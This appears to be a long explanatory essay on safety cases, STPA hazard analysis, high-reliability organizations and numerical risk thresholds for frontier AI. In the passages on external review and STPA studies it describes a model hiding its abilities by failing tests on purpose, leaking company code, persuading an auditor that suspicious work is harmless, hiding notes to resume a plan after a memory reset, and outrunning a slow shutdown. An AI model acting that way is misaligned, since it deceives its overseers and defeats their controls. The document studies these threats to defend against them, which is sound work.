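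Businesses that build products on these models also have an interest in safety cases. A hospital that buys an AI system could use the developer's safety case for the model as one component of its own. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers do not make such component cases available.

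### The charge that only the name was borrowed

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that AI safety has adopted the name of the safety case but little of the method. One of the main reasons for using safety cases on AI, given in both founding papers, is that other industries already use them. If Feakins and colleagues are right, that experience is weak evidence for the AI version, which works differently.

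Feakins and colleagues mainly object that Clymer and colleagues concentrate on the decision to deploy, when the developer has already trained the model. The developer tests it, finds nothing seriously wrong and bases the safety case on those results. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout the design, with bird-strike testing as one step among many. The equivalent choices for a language model would include whether to train it on material about biological weapons, and whether to adopt a design that makes its reasoning harder to read.

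Feakins and colleagues also find too little hazard analysis. The AI papers mostly start from a few alarming capabilities or from scheming, and some consider only catastrophes. Clymer and colleagues set the threshold for catastrophe at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a slightly wrong goal learned in training becomes a hazard only when the model could do damage on that scale, and who should decide.

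The complaint about notation is weaker. In the cyber template, the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. This breaks the rules of CAE, the notation the template uses, but GSN allows it once the engineer has broken the claim down far enough, as Hawkins explains. The diagram that Feakins and colleagues offer as a better example also rests a claim directly on evidence. The more important problem is that "no risk" is far too broad a claim for any set of tests to support on its own.

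They also object that Clymer and colleagues want regulators to review a "risk case" alongside the safety case, although the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This looks to me like a mistake in terminology, since having someone argue the opposite side is sound practice whatever it is called.

How much of the missing method could AI developers have kept? Bloomfield and Rushby list eight steps that engineers follow for something like an autopilot:

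1. Describe the environment.
2. State what the system must do.
3. Analyse the hazards.
4. Set safety requirements.
5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the finished system meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Assemble the safety case.

The first five steps are hard for a general-purpose model because its developer does not know where customers will use it. Steps 6 and 7 are hard because nobody understands in detail how a trained model works. AI developers therefore had to make some of the changes. The complaint about timing still holds, because a company can record what it decided during training and why.

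The early steps also matter most in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure in step 7. They trace the accidents to step 5, and often to earlier steps. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. A developer that relies on testing the finished model puts most of its effort into the part of the process that aviation already does well.

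The York group's own diagram covers scheming and help with weapons of mass destruction, with separate branches for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Its evidence comes from existing research, and it does not assess a particular model. It therefore shows what a fuller case would contain, but does not yet show that anyone could complete one.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

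Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) tried the stricter approach on a real example in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They used Assurance 2.0, a version of the method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed to counter wishful thinking. It requires the lower claims to together guarantee the claim above them. Reviewers record each doubt as a "defeater", which the case's writers must refute or openly accept as a remaining risk. Reviewers can also write counter-cases arguing that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield was on the team, so this was not an independent test of Assurance 2.0.

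Google DeepMind argues that to do severe harm covertly, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have some awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the case. They praised its clear structure and the decision to publish it, but found that it did not define "severe harm" or specify which tools the model would have and who inside Google would use the model.

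They judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on tests of this kind, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The hospital example has the same weakness.

The reviewers also disputed the other half, Google DeepMind's assumption that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They cited the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, although nobody had hidden anything. The example refutes the assumption as worded. It is less clear that it supports the worry about scheming, because we cannot infer from an accident that got past ordinary checks how often deliberate sabotage would.

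The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and they held it to the standard for deployment. Their findings are therefore better evidence about the state of the art than about the company's conduct, and they say much the same. They also doubt that companies in a hurry to release products will want to wait for such a review, which took four person-months for the first round alone, with no reply from the developer.

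### Whether the method suits an adversary

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, objects to the comparison with safety engineering. Aircraft have a huge number of parts that engineers understand and can test, and the difficulty is managing the complexity. An AI system may consist of one network that nobody understands and a few simple tools around it. The danger comes from an adversary, either a malicious user or the AI itself. Shlegeris thinks the problem is more like guarding against disloyal employees, and points out that using safety cases against adversaries is still experimental. Feakins and colleagues partly support this, noting that engineers have historically kept safety cases and security cases separate.

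Putting numbers on the hospital example shows how strong the objection is. Suppose that before the tests, the company gives a 90% chance that the model cannot write exploits, a 9% chance that it can and would solve about one task in twenty, and a 1% chance that it can but would fail on purpose. After 200 failures, the 9% falls to almost zero, while the 1% rises slightly, to 1.1%. Further failures would not lower it, because a model that hides its ability fails just as reliably as one that has none.

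One reply is that AI systems need not be adversaries. Alignment research aims to keep them from becoming adversaries, and if nobody can yet write a convincing safety case, that is worth knowing. Shlegeris conceded that a case would not have to treat the AI as an adversary if its developer could show that it was not one. A second reply is that a case can assume the model is hostile, as the UK institute's control sketch does. The strength of its conclusion then depends on how well a team plays the hostile model, and a future model may use attacks that the team did not think of.

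I think Shlegeris is right about the evidence but less persuasive about the format. Hidden abilities are a problem for anyone who relies on behavioural tests, with or without a safety case, and writing out the argument at least shows where it depends on the model not hiding anything. Following the full British method from the first day of training would not remove the problem, so the objection applies to the original method as much as to the altered one.

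Greenblatt doubts that developers could meet a high standard in time. Even if unusually favourable evidence left only a 3% chance of scheming, a company that wanted to keep existential risk to 0.25% would need other safeguards to reduce the risk a further twelvefold. Greenblatt puts the chance of companies succeeding at under 20% if AI that outperforms top human experts arrives within four years, and expects them to go ahead regardless. Supporters of safety cases reply that the requirement is meant to stop companies from deploying systems they cannot justify. It can do this only if a government is willing to enforce it.

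### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

Greenblatt also thinks that writing safety cases would be bad for researchers' judgement, because they would have to argue that a model is safe. Greenblatt would rather they collected evidence about the risk, including clear evidence of danger that could persuade outsiders.

Safety engineers have argued about this for years. The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson of MIT, who developed a rival approach to hazard analysis and wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). Hawkins summarizes the main criticisms. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. They often begin when the design is finished and too expensive to change, and they may end up treating the document as the goal.

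In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, said in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the manufacturer had written the case and hardly anyone at the aircraft's home base knew it existed. It left 40% of the risks unresolved, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, put the safety case's cost at over £400,000 and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

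Not everyone accepts that the bias is so damaging. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why, if it is, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from it. The question was fair at the time, but the 737 MAX crashes have since made aviation a less convincing example.

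Habli, Alexander and Hawkins answered critics of safety cases more carefully in 2020. They consider confirmation bias a credible worry, but say some other criticisms rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. If the York group's account is right, that belief is close to the truth for AI.

The Nimrod case had the same defect, since it was written decades after the design. Experts from York told Haddon-Cave that trying to reconstruct such a case afterwards was counterproductive. The disaster is therefore much stronger evidence against writing the case afterwards and leaving out the people who operate the system than against the original method.

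Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them. The review recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, keep them short, involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. This is similar to Greenblatt's preference for risk reports.

Joshua Clymer, who led the March 2024 paper, reports the opposite of what Greenblatt fears. Trying to write safety cases made Clymer notice failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear among millions of users. Both effects are plausible, and nobody seems to have measured either. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in the industries that have used them longest, although practitioners mostly believe they do.

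The counter-cases in Assurance 2.0 are the most direct remedy, because they make somebody responsible for arguing that the system is dangerous. Barrett and colleagues found several gaps this way. They also weighed each piece of evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found that this helped them think, but that the results were not directly useful.

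### A regulator with room to give way

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a political objection. A law can require AI companies to take specific steps or to produce a safety case that satisfies a regulator. The second kind of law lets the regulator decide what counts as adequate. A regulator who does not take the worst dangers seriously could approve almost anything, and a government could pressure one who does, perhaps by saying that approval is in the national interest.

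Others replied that this is true of any flexible regulation, and that many agencies handle the trade-off reasonably well. American agencies, for instance, usually have to invite outside comments before they make a rule, which limits how far one company can bend the process. Ngo answered that specific rules are still harder to bend once they have passed. They also go out of date faster, possibly within months in AI.

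This objection is aimed at the original British approach, which is deliberately flexible. ONR tells inspectors not to insist on any particular notation or structure and to ask whether the operator has shown safety by logical argument and evidence. Clymer and colleagues suggested turning some safety arguments into hard standards, which would partly address Ngo's concern, but Feakins and colleagues criticize this suggestion as contrary to the spirit of a safety case.

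In June 2026 Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) announced shorter guidance in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), after a taskforce commissioned by the prime minister had called for a fundamental reset. The government wants new nuclear plants sooner and at lower cost. ONR says that safety standards will stay as strong as before and that it wants operators to use their safety cases again, instead of writing them mainly to satisfy the regulator. Haddon-Cave had asked for much the same after the Nimrod crash, so the reform may well be good. But a regulator that had given in to political pressure would probably announce it in similar words, and outsiders would need to read the next few safety cases to tell the difference.

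## Hazard analysis of whole systems and organizations

A safety case covers only the hazards its writers thought of, and AI developers have mostly looked for hazards through workshops and expert discussion. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who criticizes safety cases, developed a more systematic way to search for hazards. It is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of accidents she proposed in the early 2000s.

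Fault trees, the older alternative, mostly trace an accident to parts that failed. Leveson argues that many modern accidents happen while every part works as intended. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The local ferries moved the cars with their engines off, so the device disabled them, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

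STAMP treats safety as a control problem. A controller is a person, program or organization that gives commands to something and receives feedback about it, so managers and regulators count as controllers. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, which represents the state of the thing it controls. Accidents happen when controllers do not keep the system within its safety limits, often because their process models are wrong.

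*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) applies the theory to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators restarting a reactor warmed it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted and produced gas. The protective devices all worked as designed, including an automatic system that had closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas. With the outlet closed, the pressure rose until the reactor exploded.

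The causes extended to management and government. Managers had assigned the restart to operators without the required qualifications, and no safety expert had reviewed the operators' instructions. Government inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper. An AI company that keeps changing a model after testing it could repeat Shell's mistake with the catalyst.

### The four steps on a late test result

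Leveson and Thomas's handbook teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a procedure based on this theory. Suppose a company plans to release a model at 9 a.m. on Thursday. The safety lead approved the release on Monday, after the model failed at every hacking task it was tested on. At 11 p.m. on Wednesday, a tester gives the model a new tool and it breaks into a practice network.

The analysts begin with the losses that people want to avoid, in this case a serious cyberattack carried out with the model's help. They then name the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that the designers can influence and that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. For example, a nuclear operator can control whether radioactive material escapes but not the wind, so the escape is the hazard. The hazard here is that the public can use a model whose abilities exceed its safeguards.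 Reversing that statement gives the safety constraint that the company must not let the public use such a model.

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who commands whom and what each controller knows.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can order the company to withdraw a model | The company's published safety report |
| Chief executive | Sets or moves the launch date | A weekly summary from the safety lead |
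| Safety lead | Approves a release or asks for a hold | A test summary that closed on Monday |
| Deployment engineers | Switch the model on or off | The launch schedule |

The third step is to identify how each command could be unsafe. Thomas (2013) lists four ways, applied here to the safety lead's request for a hold.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The lead does not ask for a hold, although the safeguards are too weak |
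| Giving it when it creates a hazard | The lead holds the new model, so customers keep using an older one with weaker safeguards |
| Giving it too early or too late | The request arrives after the engineers have switched the model on |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | The lead lifts the hold before anyone has strengthened the safeguards |

Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that would explain each unsafe action. The lead might not ask for a hold because the tester recorded the new result in a database, while the lead relies on Monday's summary and still believes the model cannot hack. Or the lead might hear about the result at midnight but have no power to move the launch date, and the chief executive might not answer until the model is on sale. Having a new test result cancel the approval automatically could address the first scenario, and letting the lead stop a launch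 without the chief executive's approval could address the second.

The test found the dangerous ability ten hours before the launch, but the person making the decision did not read the database of results. Further testing of the model would not reveal this hazard, because it would only add results to the same database.

### Findings from AI systems

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology makes the general argument for applying these ideas to AI. The paper discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe argues that if the designers had considered what a false accusation would do to a family, they would have seen the need for proper legal protection. A more accurate system would have accused fewer innocent families,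 but it would not have given those still accused a way to object. Dobbe explains this and other accidents in hindsight, so the cases do not show that analysts would have found the hazards in advance.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three systems: a warning system for infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin doser and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The method's four steps worked with some changes. The warning system was meant to advise doctors, but if a hospital requires doctors to follow it, the system in effect controls them. Rismani and colleagues also found a kind of scenario that they consider specific to AI, in which retraining or wider use gives a system abilities that its safeguards do not cover.

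In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a published sketch of a safety case for an untrusted model working inside an AI company, looking for ways the model could leak the company's code. In one scenario, staff detect an attempted leak but delay the shutdown because managers want the research finished and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, the model persuades a human auditor that suspicious work is harmless. In a third, the model hides notes in ordinary files so that it can resume its plan after a memory reset.

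The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it is weak evidence that STPA is better than other methods. Mylius concedes that another systematic method might have revealed the same gaps. But the delayed shutdown is a problem in the company, and no test of the model would have revealed it.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a similar setting, a coding agent inside a generic frontier developer, which they reconstructed from public documents. They combined STPA with two related methods, one of which checks a written plan for missing controllers. Using that method, they found that published safety frameworks name someone who can widen a model's deployment but nobody who can narrow it. Companies may have assigned that job internally, but outsiders cannot check.

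Carlucci and colleagues also found that a shutdown order can come too late even when everyone does the right thing. Suppose a monitor flags an agent's session after 30 minutes, a reviewer takes 15 minutes to decide, and the shutdown takes one minute. An agent that needs 20 minutes to copy a secret file will have finished 26 minutes before it is shut down. A more accurate monitor would not help unless it was also faster.

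Carlucci and colleagues use their other method to look for harm from ordinary variation in people's work. Reviewers who read an agent's explanation alongside its code may check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. Over months, the agent's tests and documents may also become part of the standard by which reviewers judge its later work. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the researchers had no access to a company's operations and could not confirm that either occurs.

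### High-reliability organizations

STPA can show that someone needs the authority to stop a launch, but not whether that person will dare to use it. Research on high-reliability organizations studies such habits. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley began to study aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants that had few serious accidents despite dangerous work. Karl Weick and two colleagues later described five habits that such organizations share:

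- They treat small errors as signs of larger trouble.
- They distrust simple explanations.
- They pay close attention to front-line work.
- They practise recovering from errors.
- They let the people with the most relevant knowledge decide in an emergency, whatever their rank.

On an aircraft carrier, a junior sailor who sees a problem on the deck can stop a landing. An AI company with the same practice would let a tester who found a problem stop a launch.

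Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, brought this work to AI in a short 2018 paper. Dietterich argued that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI system together must function as a high-reliability organization, and that the AI system should therefore watch for anomalies and near misses in its own behaviour and the human team's. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the research to AI developers themselves. In a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, Hendrycks and two colleagues treated organizational accidents as one of four main sources of danger.

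It is uncertain how much the five habits would help an AI company. The researchers chose organizations with good safety records, so their studies do not show how many accident-prone organizations had the same habits. A carrier crew also repeats the same landing thousands of times, while a frontier developer releases a different model every few months.

Leveson's more basic objection, which Dobbe lists as the first of seven lessons, is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A company can follow its launch procedure perfectly every time and still release a dangerous model if the procedure is wrong. The objection applies less to the habit of looking for signs of trouble, which could lead someone to notice the faulty procedure.

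### Who uses these methods

Leveson reports wide use of STPA in aviation, defence and the car industry. In AI safety, it has reached textbooks and research papers. Hendrycks's 2024 textbook teaches STAMP and high-reliability organizations, and Touzet and colleagues include STPA among the methods that AI risk modellers should adapt. Mylius did the frontier study on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, supervised by Benjamin Hilton, who had co-written the safety case sketch that Mylius set out to find gaps in.

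Evidence that frontier developers use these methods is harder to find. Mylius noted in 2025 that their safety frameworks described no structured way of identifying hazards, and Carlucci and colleagues were still urging developers to adopt one in June 2026. A company could be using STPA without publishing the results. Google has tried STPA for improving the reliability of its online services, but that is a different problem from the safety of a frontier model.

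Government advisers have given the approach limited attention. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, points out that the first full International AI Safety Report, by 96 experts, acknowledged the need for system safety but left it out of the executive summary. Dobbe also calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because safety depends on where and how people use a system. If that is right, an analyst could judge a model's safety only in a particular deployment.

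In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a systems safety engineer described talking with some AI organizations and meeting "serious scepticism" about whether system safety applied to their work, compared with the usual techniques of computer science. The engineer also thought that many safety professionals underestimate how new the problem of alignment is. This is one person's account, and it does not name the organizations or give the sceptics' reasons, so readers cannot judge whether those reasons were good.

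In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), most of them at Google, introduced STPA and an older method to 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewees liked the methods' structure, but one product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Companies rewarded product teams for launching, and interviewees wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they invested in it. These were first impressions from interviews of about an hour, and nobody had tried the method on a real project.

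Such evidence is thin. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in every comparison, STPA had found everything the older methods found and more, at much lower cost. But in 2026 Leveson wrote that there had been very few scientific comparisons and that the published ones had methodological weaknesses. One weakness is that they often compared experts in an older method with beginners in STPA, which puts STPA at a disadvantage. Even so, the interviewees had good reason to ask for more proof.

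### Effort and the analyst's judgement

Mylius's diagram has at least 24 commands. Checking each for four ways it could be unsafe produces 96 questions, and if each question had three scenarios, the team would have almost 300 scenarios to review. Mylius argues that a company can limit this work by starting with the losses it fears most and reusing much of the analysis for later models. In Google's trial, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and fixing these early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. John Thomas co-wrote both the account of that trial and the STPA handbook, so an outside assessment would be more convincing.

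Five months is longer than the gap between some model releases, but two part-time engineers cost very little compared with training a frontier model. The remedies may cost more than the analysis. For example, giving a safety lead the power to stop a launch could cost the company weeks of sales.

Results also depend on who does the analysis. Mylius listed 18 hazards for an agent working inside an AI company, while Carlucci and colleagues listed eight for a similar agent. The handbook advises grouping hazards when there are more than about seven to ten and warns against naming individual components, yet several of Mylius's hazards name the AI agent. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would produce different lists, and say the method makes their judgements open to inspection. This helps a reviewer who disagrees with a listed hazard, but the reviewer can easily miss a hazard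 that the analyst also missed.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can keep a system within its limits, not by the probability and severity of failures. This avoids invented numbers, but it gives little help to a company that has 300 scenarios and must choose which 20 to spend its money on fixing. Analysts can trace each scenario to the loss it would cause and start with the worst losses, but scenarios that lead to the same loss may differ a thousandfold in likelihood. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their scenarios without data from inside a company.

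Some remedies, such as cancelling an approval when a new test result arrives, take so little effort that a company can justify them without estimating a probability. For more demanding remedies, a company could use STPA to find the scenarios and then estimate their likelihood by other means. The estimates would be no better than those in other AI risk models, but they would cover management failures that a model built around an attacker's steps leaves out.

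### A control structure that changes

STPA assumes that an analyst can diagram who controls what. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether the method suits AI, because developers often specify a system's behaviour through examples rather than explicit procedures. It also warns that the more detailed an analysis is, the more readily people may mistake passing it for being safe.

The diagram can also go out of date. A coding agent may start by carrying out a programmer's instructions and later review other agents' code, write the tests and suggest changes to its own permissions. Carlucci and colleagues add that replacing the model can change the agent's behaviour overnight, while the monitors remain tuned to the old model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) limits its framework to a simple control loop.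 It leaves multi-agent and self-improving systems to future work, and calls the framework's use on AGI an open question.

A company can deal with part of this by redrawing the diagram whenever it replaces a model or gives one a new permission. That works only if people decide which permissions the model has. A capable model might acquire permissions nobody gave it, or give its controllers false feedback so that the diagram looks correct when it is not. Analysts can write such deception into a scenario, as Mylius did with the persuaded auditor, but only if they think of it.

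## Numerical limits on acceptable risk

Hazard analysis can identify hundreds of scenarios, and no company can eliminate the risk in all of them. Regulators of nuclear power, chemical plants and aviation have therefore set numerical limits on the risk that remains. AI companies and lawmakers have mostly set other kinds of limits.

### The British tolerability bands

Sir Frank Layfield led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 he recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. The HSE later applied the same approach to other hazards, and its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three bands by a person's chance of dying in a year.

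| Band | Annual risk of death | Operator's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, except in rare cases |
| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | Reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing beyond good practice |

In the middle band, the operator has met the limit but must still look for further safeguards and adopt each one unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It mentioned a suggestion that costs of up to ten times the benefit could still be proportionate. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident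 that kills 1,000 people. A safeguard that halves this chance saves 0.005 lives a year on average, worth £8,250, so the operator might have to spend up to £82,500 a year on it.

The upper limits rarely affect decisions, because the risks in most industries are far below them. In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work. Public reaction often matters more than the average risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing adventure centres, although few people had died at them.

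### Accidents that kill many people at once

HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents. For a single industrial site, it regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion comes from a study of the industrial installations on Canvey Island in the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements.

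A frequency–number (F–N) curve shows how often accidents kill N or more people. To extend the 50-death criterion, the HSE guidance for inspectors assumes a line on which an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. The line is

F(N) = 0.01 ÷ N

where F(N) is the highest tolerable frequency per year.

Suppose an AI company estimates that its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills a million people (the figures are invented). The line's limit for a million deaths is 0.01 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1 in 100 million a year, so the risk is 10,000 times too high. But the individual limit doesn't depend on how many people die together. A randomly chosen person's chance of dying in the accident is only about 1 in 80 million a year, which is far inside the broadly acceptable band.

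The same conflict appears with estimates of human extinction, for which the line allows a chance of about 1 in 800 billion a year. The table spreads each of three forecasts from earlier sections evenly over the years it covers. It counts David Thorstad's estimate, which was for humanity permanently losing power to AI, as an estimate of extinction.

| Forecast | Chance per year | Individual band | Times above the F–N line |
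|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the 2022 tournament, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | Unacceptable | 300 million |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 21,000 | Tolerable | 40 million |
| Thorstad, 0.00002% by 2070 | 1 in 250 million | Broadly acceptable | 3,000 |

The forecasts fall into three different bands for individual risk, but all are far above the line. This does not prove that developing AI is intolerable. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Extending it from 50 deaths to eight billion takes it much further from its intended use. At that scale almost any estimate above zero exceeds the line, so it cannot be used to tell a careful AI project from a reckless one.

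### Targets for reactors

Reactor regulators also set targets for events inside the plant. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, goes back to F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. In 1967 Farmer proposed judging reactors by how often accidents of each size would happen, measuring size by the amount of radioactive iodine released. American regulators had no method for estimating those frequencies until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The commission's advisers proposed trial limits in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident, and the commission issued its final policy in 1986.

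The advisers proposed a goal of no more than one large-scale fuel melt in 10,000 reactor-years. They thought a much lower frequency would be too hard to demonstrate, given possible sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. They added a limit on large releases after a melt, so that operators would have to prepare for accidents as well as prevent them. They used coal as the benchmark for delayed cancer deaths, setting the upper limit for a nuclear plant at 10 deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours, the low end of the estimated 10 to 200 deaths from a coal plant's pollution. They also gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, which makes 1,000 deaths in one accident count as about 4,000.

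An NRC staff paper (1997) gives the target for core damage as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a separate target for large early releases. It adds that staff had not quantified their confidence when they used the safety goals. The NRC had also told staff to use the goals for general rules and not for specific licensing decisions. The numbers began as benchmarks for regulators even in the nuclear industry, which did most to develop quantified risk assessment.

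### Risk thresholds for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed similar limits for AI. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, at which a company must add safeguards or stop.

They recommend using a risk threshold to help choose the capability threshold. Suppose a government decides that AI may add at most a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a biological attack with more than 1,000 deaths, and that 20 groups a year try to carry one out (these figures are also invented). A model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most about 1 in 200,000. The company looks for the test score at which the model would give that much help and sets its capability threshold there. If 200 groups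 are trying, the permitted increase is a tenth as large.

Risk thresholds have some clear advantages. They can express the risks from cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same units, which helps a company avoid spending heavily on the smaller risk while neglecting the larger one. Choosing the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Thresholds also leave companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

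Someone still has to choose what a limit covers and how high to set it. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic releases and blast, and regulators later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. AI would need a similar decision about whether a limit covers one model, one company or the whole industry, since five companies that each just met a limit could together create five times the risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths varied by a factor of 100,000 between industries and countries. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose the level.

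In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, told the Guardian that companies building superintelligence should calculate the probability of losing control of it, and that it was not enough to "feel good about it". He named this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb. In Pearl Buck's 1959 account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of the first test destroying the world had been more than about three in a million.

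Tegmark's own estimate was about 90%. It drew on *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper he wrote with three MIT students that modelled weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. In its examples, supervision succeeded less than 52% of the time when the stronger system was 400 points ahead on the Elo scale, a gap at which the stronger chess player would expect to score about 10 points out of 11. The paper measured skill in games such as debate, not how often a real system would escape control. The 90% figure is also conditional on somebody building a superintelligence, so comparing it with an annual limit would require estimating when that will happen.

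### Why companies measure capabilities instead

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published capability thresholds by mid-2024, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still describes this as the usual practice in 2026. Companies use capability thresholds mainly because they can test what a model can do more reliably than they can estimate how much harm will follow. Koessler and colleagues accept this reason and, for now, want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds and treat a risk estimate as one consideration among several. If an estimate exceeds the limit, for example, the company might have to notify its board or run more tests.

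The drawback of capability thresholds is that capability is only one cause of harm. Touzet and colleagues call capability scores inputs to a risk model rather than its output. A model that can help design a weapon is less dangerous if few people want such a weapon and laboratories check the orders they receive than if many people want one and orders go unchecked. If a threshold is set without estimating the likelihood of harm, nobody can tell whether it is too strict or too lax.

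Some companies also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, which may be the world without AI, their own last model or a competitor's. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that a moving baseline can hide a rise in total risk. If each model may be 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth successor can be 2.6 times as risky as the original even though every model met the limit.

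### What the rules require

At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments let each company define its thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or other factors, and set no numerical limit.

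The EU's code of practice requires companies to define criteria for accepting each serious risk and to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. It does not set a probability above which a risk is unacceptable. Companies are to define risk tiers mainly by a model's capabilities, and they may add risk estimates. An estimate can be a percentage range with an amount of damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate". Companies must also include a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests miss something or users get round the safeguards. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, they often leave this margin out.

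California's SB 53 sets a severity threshold. Jackson and colleagues summarize it as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, though the statute also counts serious injuries toward the 50. Developers must publish how they assess whether a model could pose a risk of that severity.

| Rule | Severity | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Each company decides | None |
| EU code of practice | Each company decides, for each serious risk | None |
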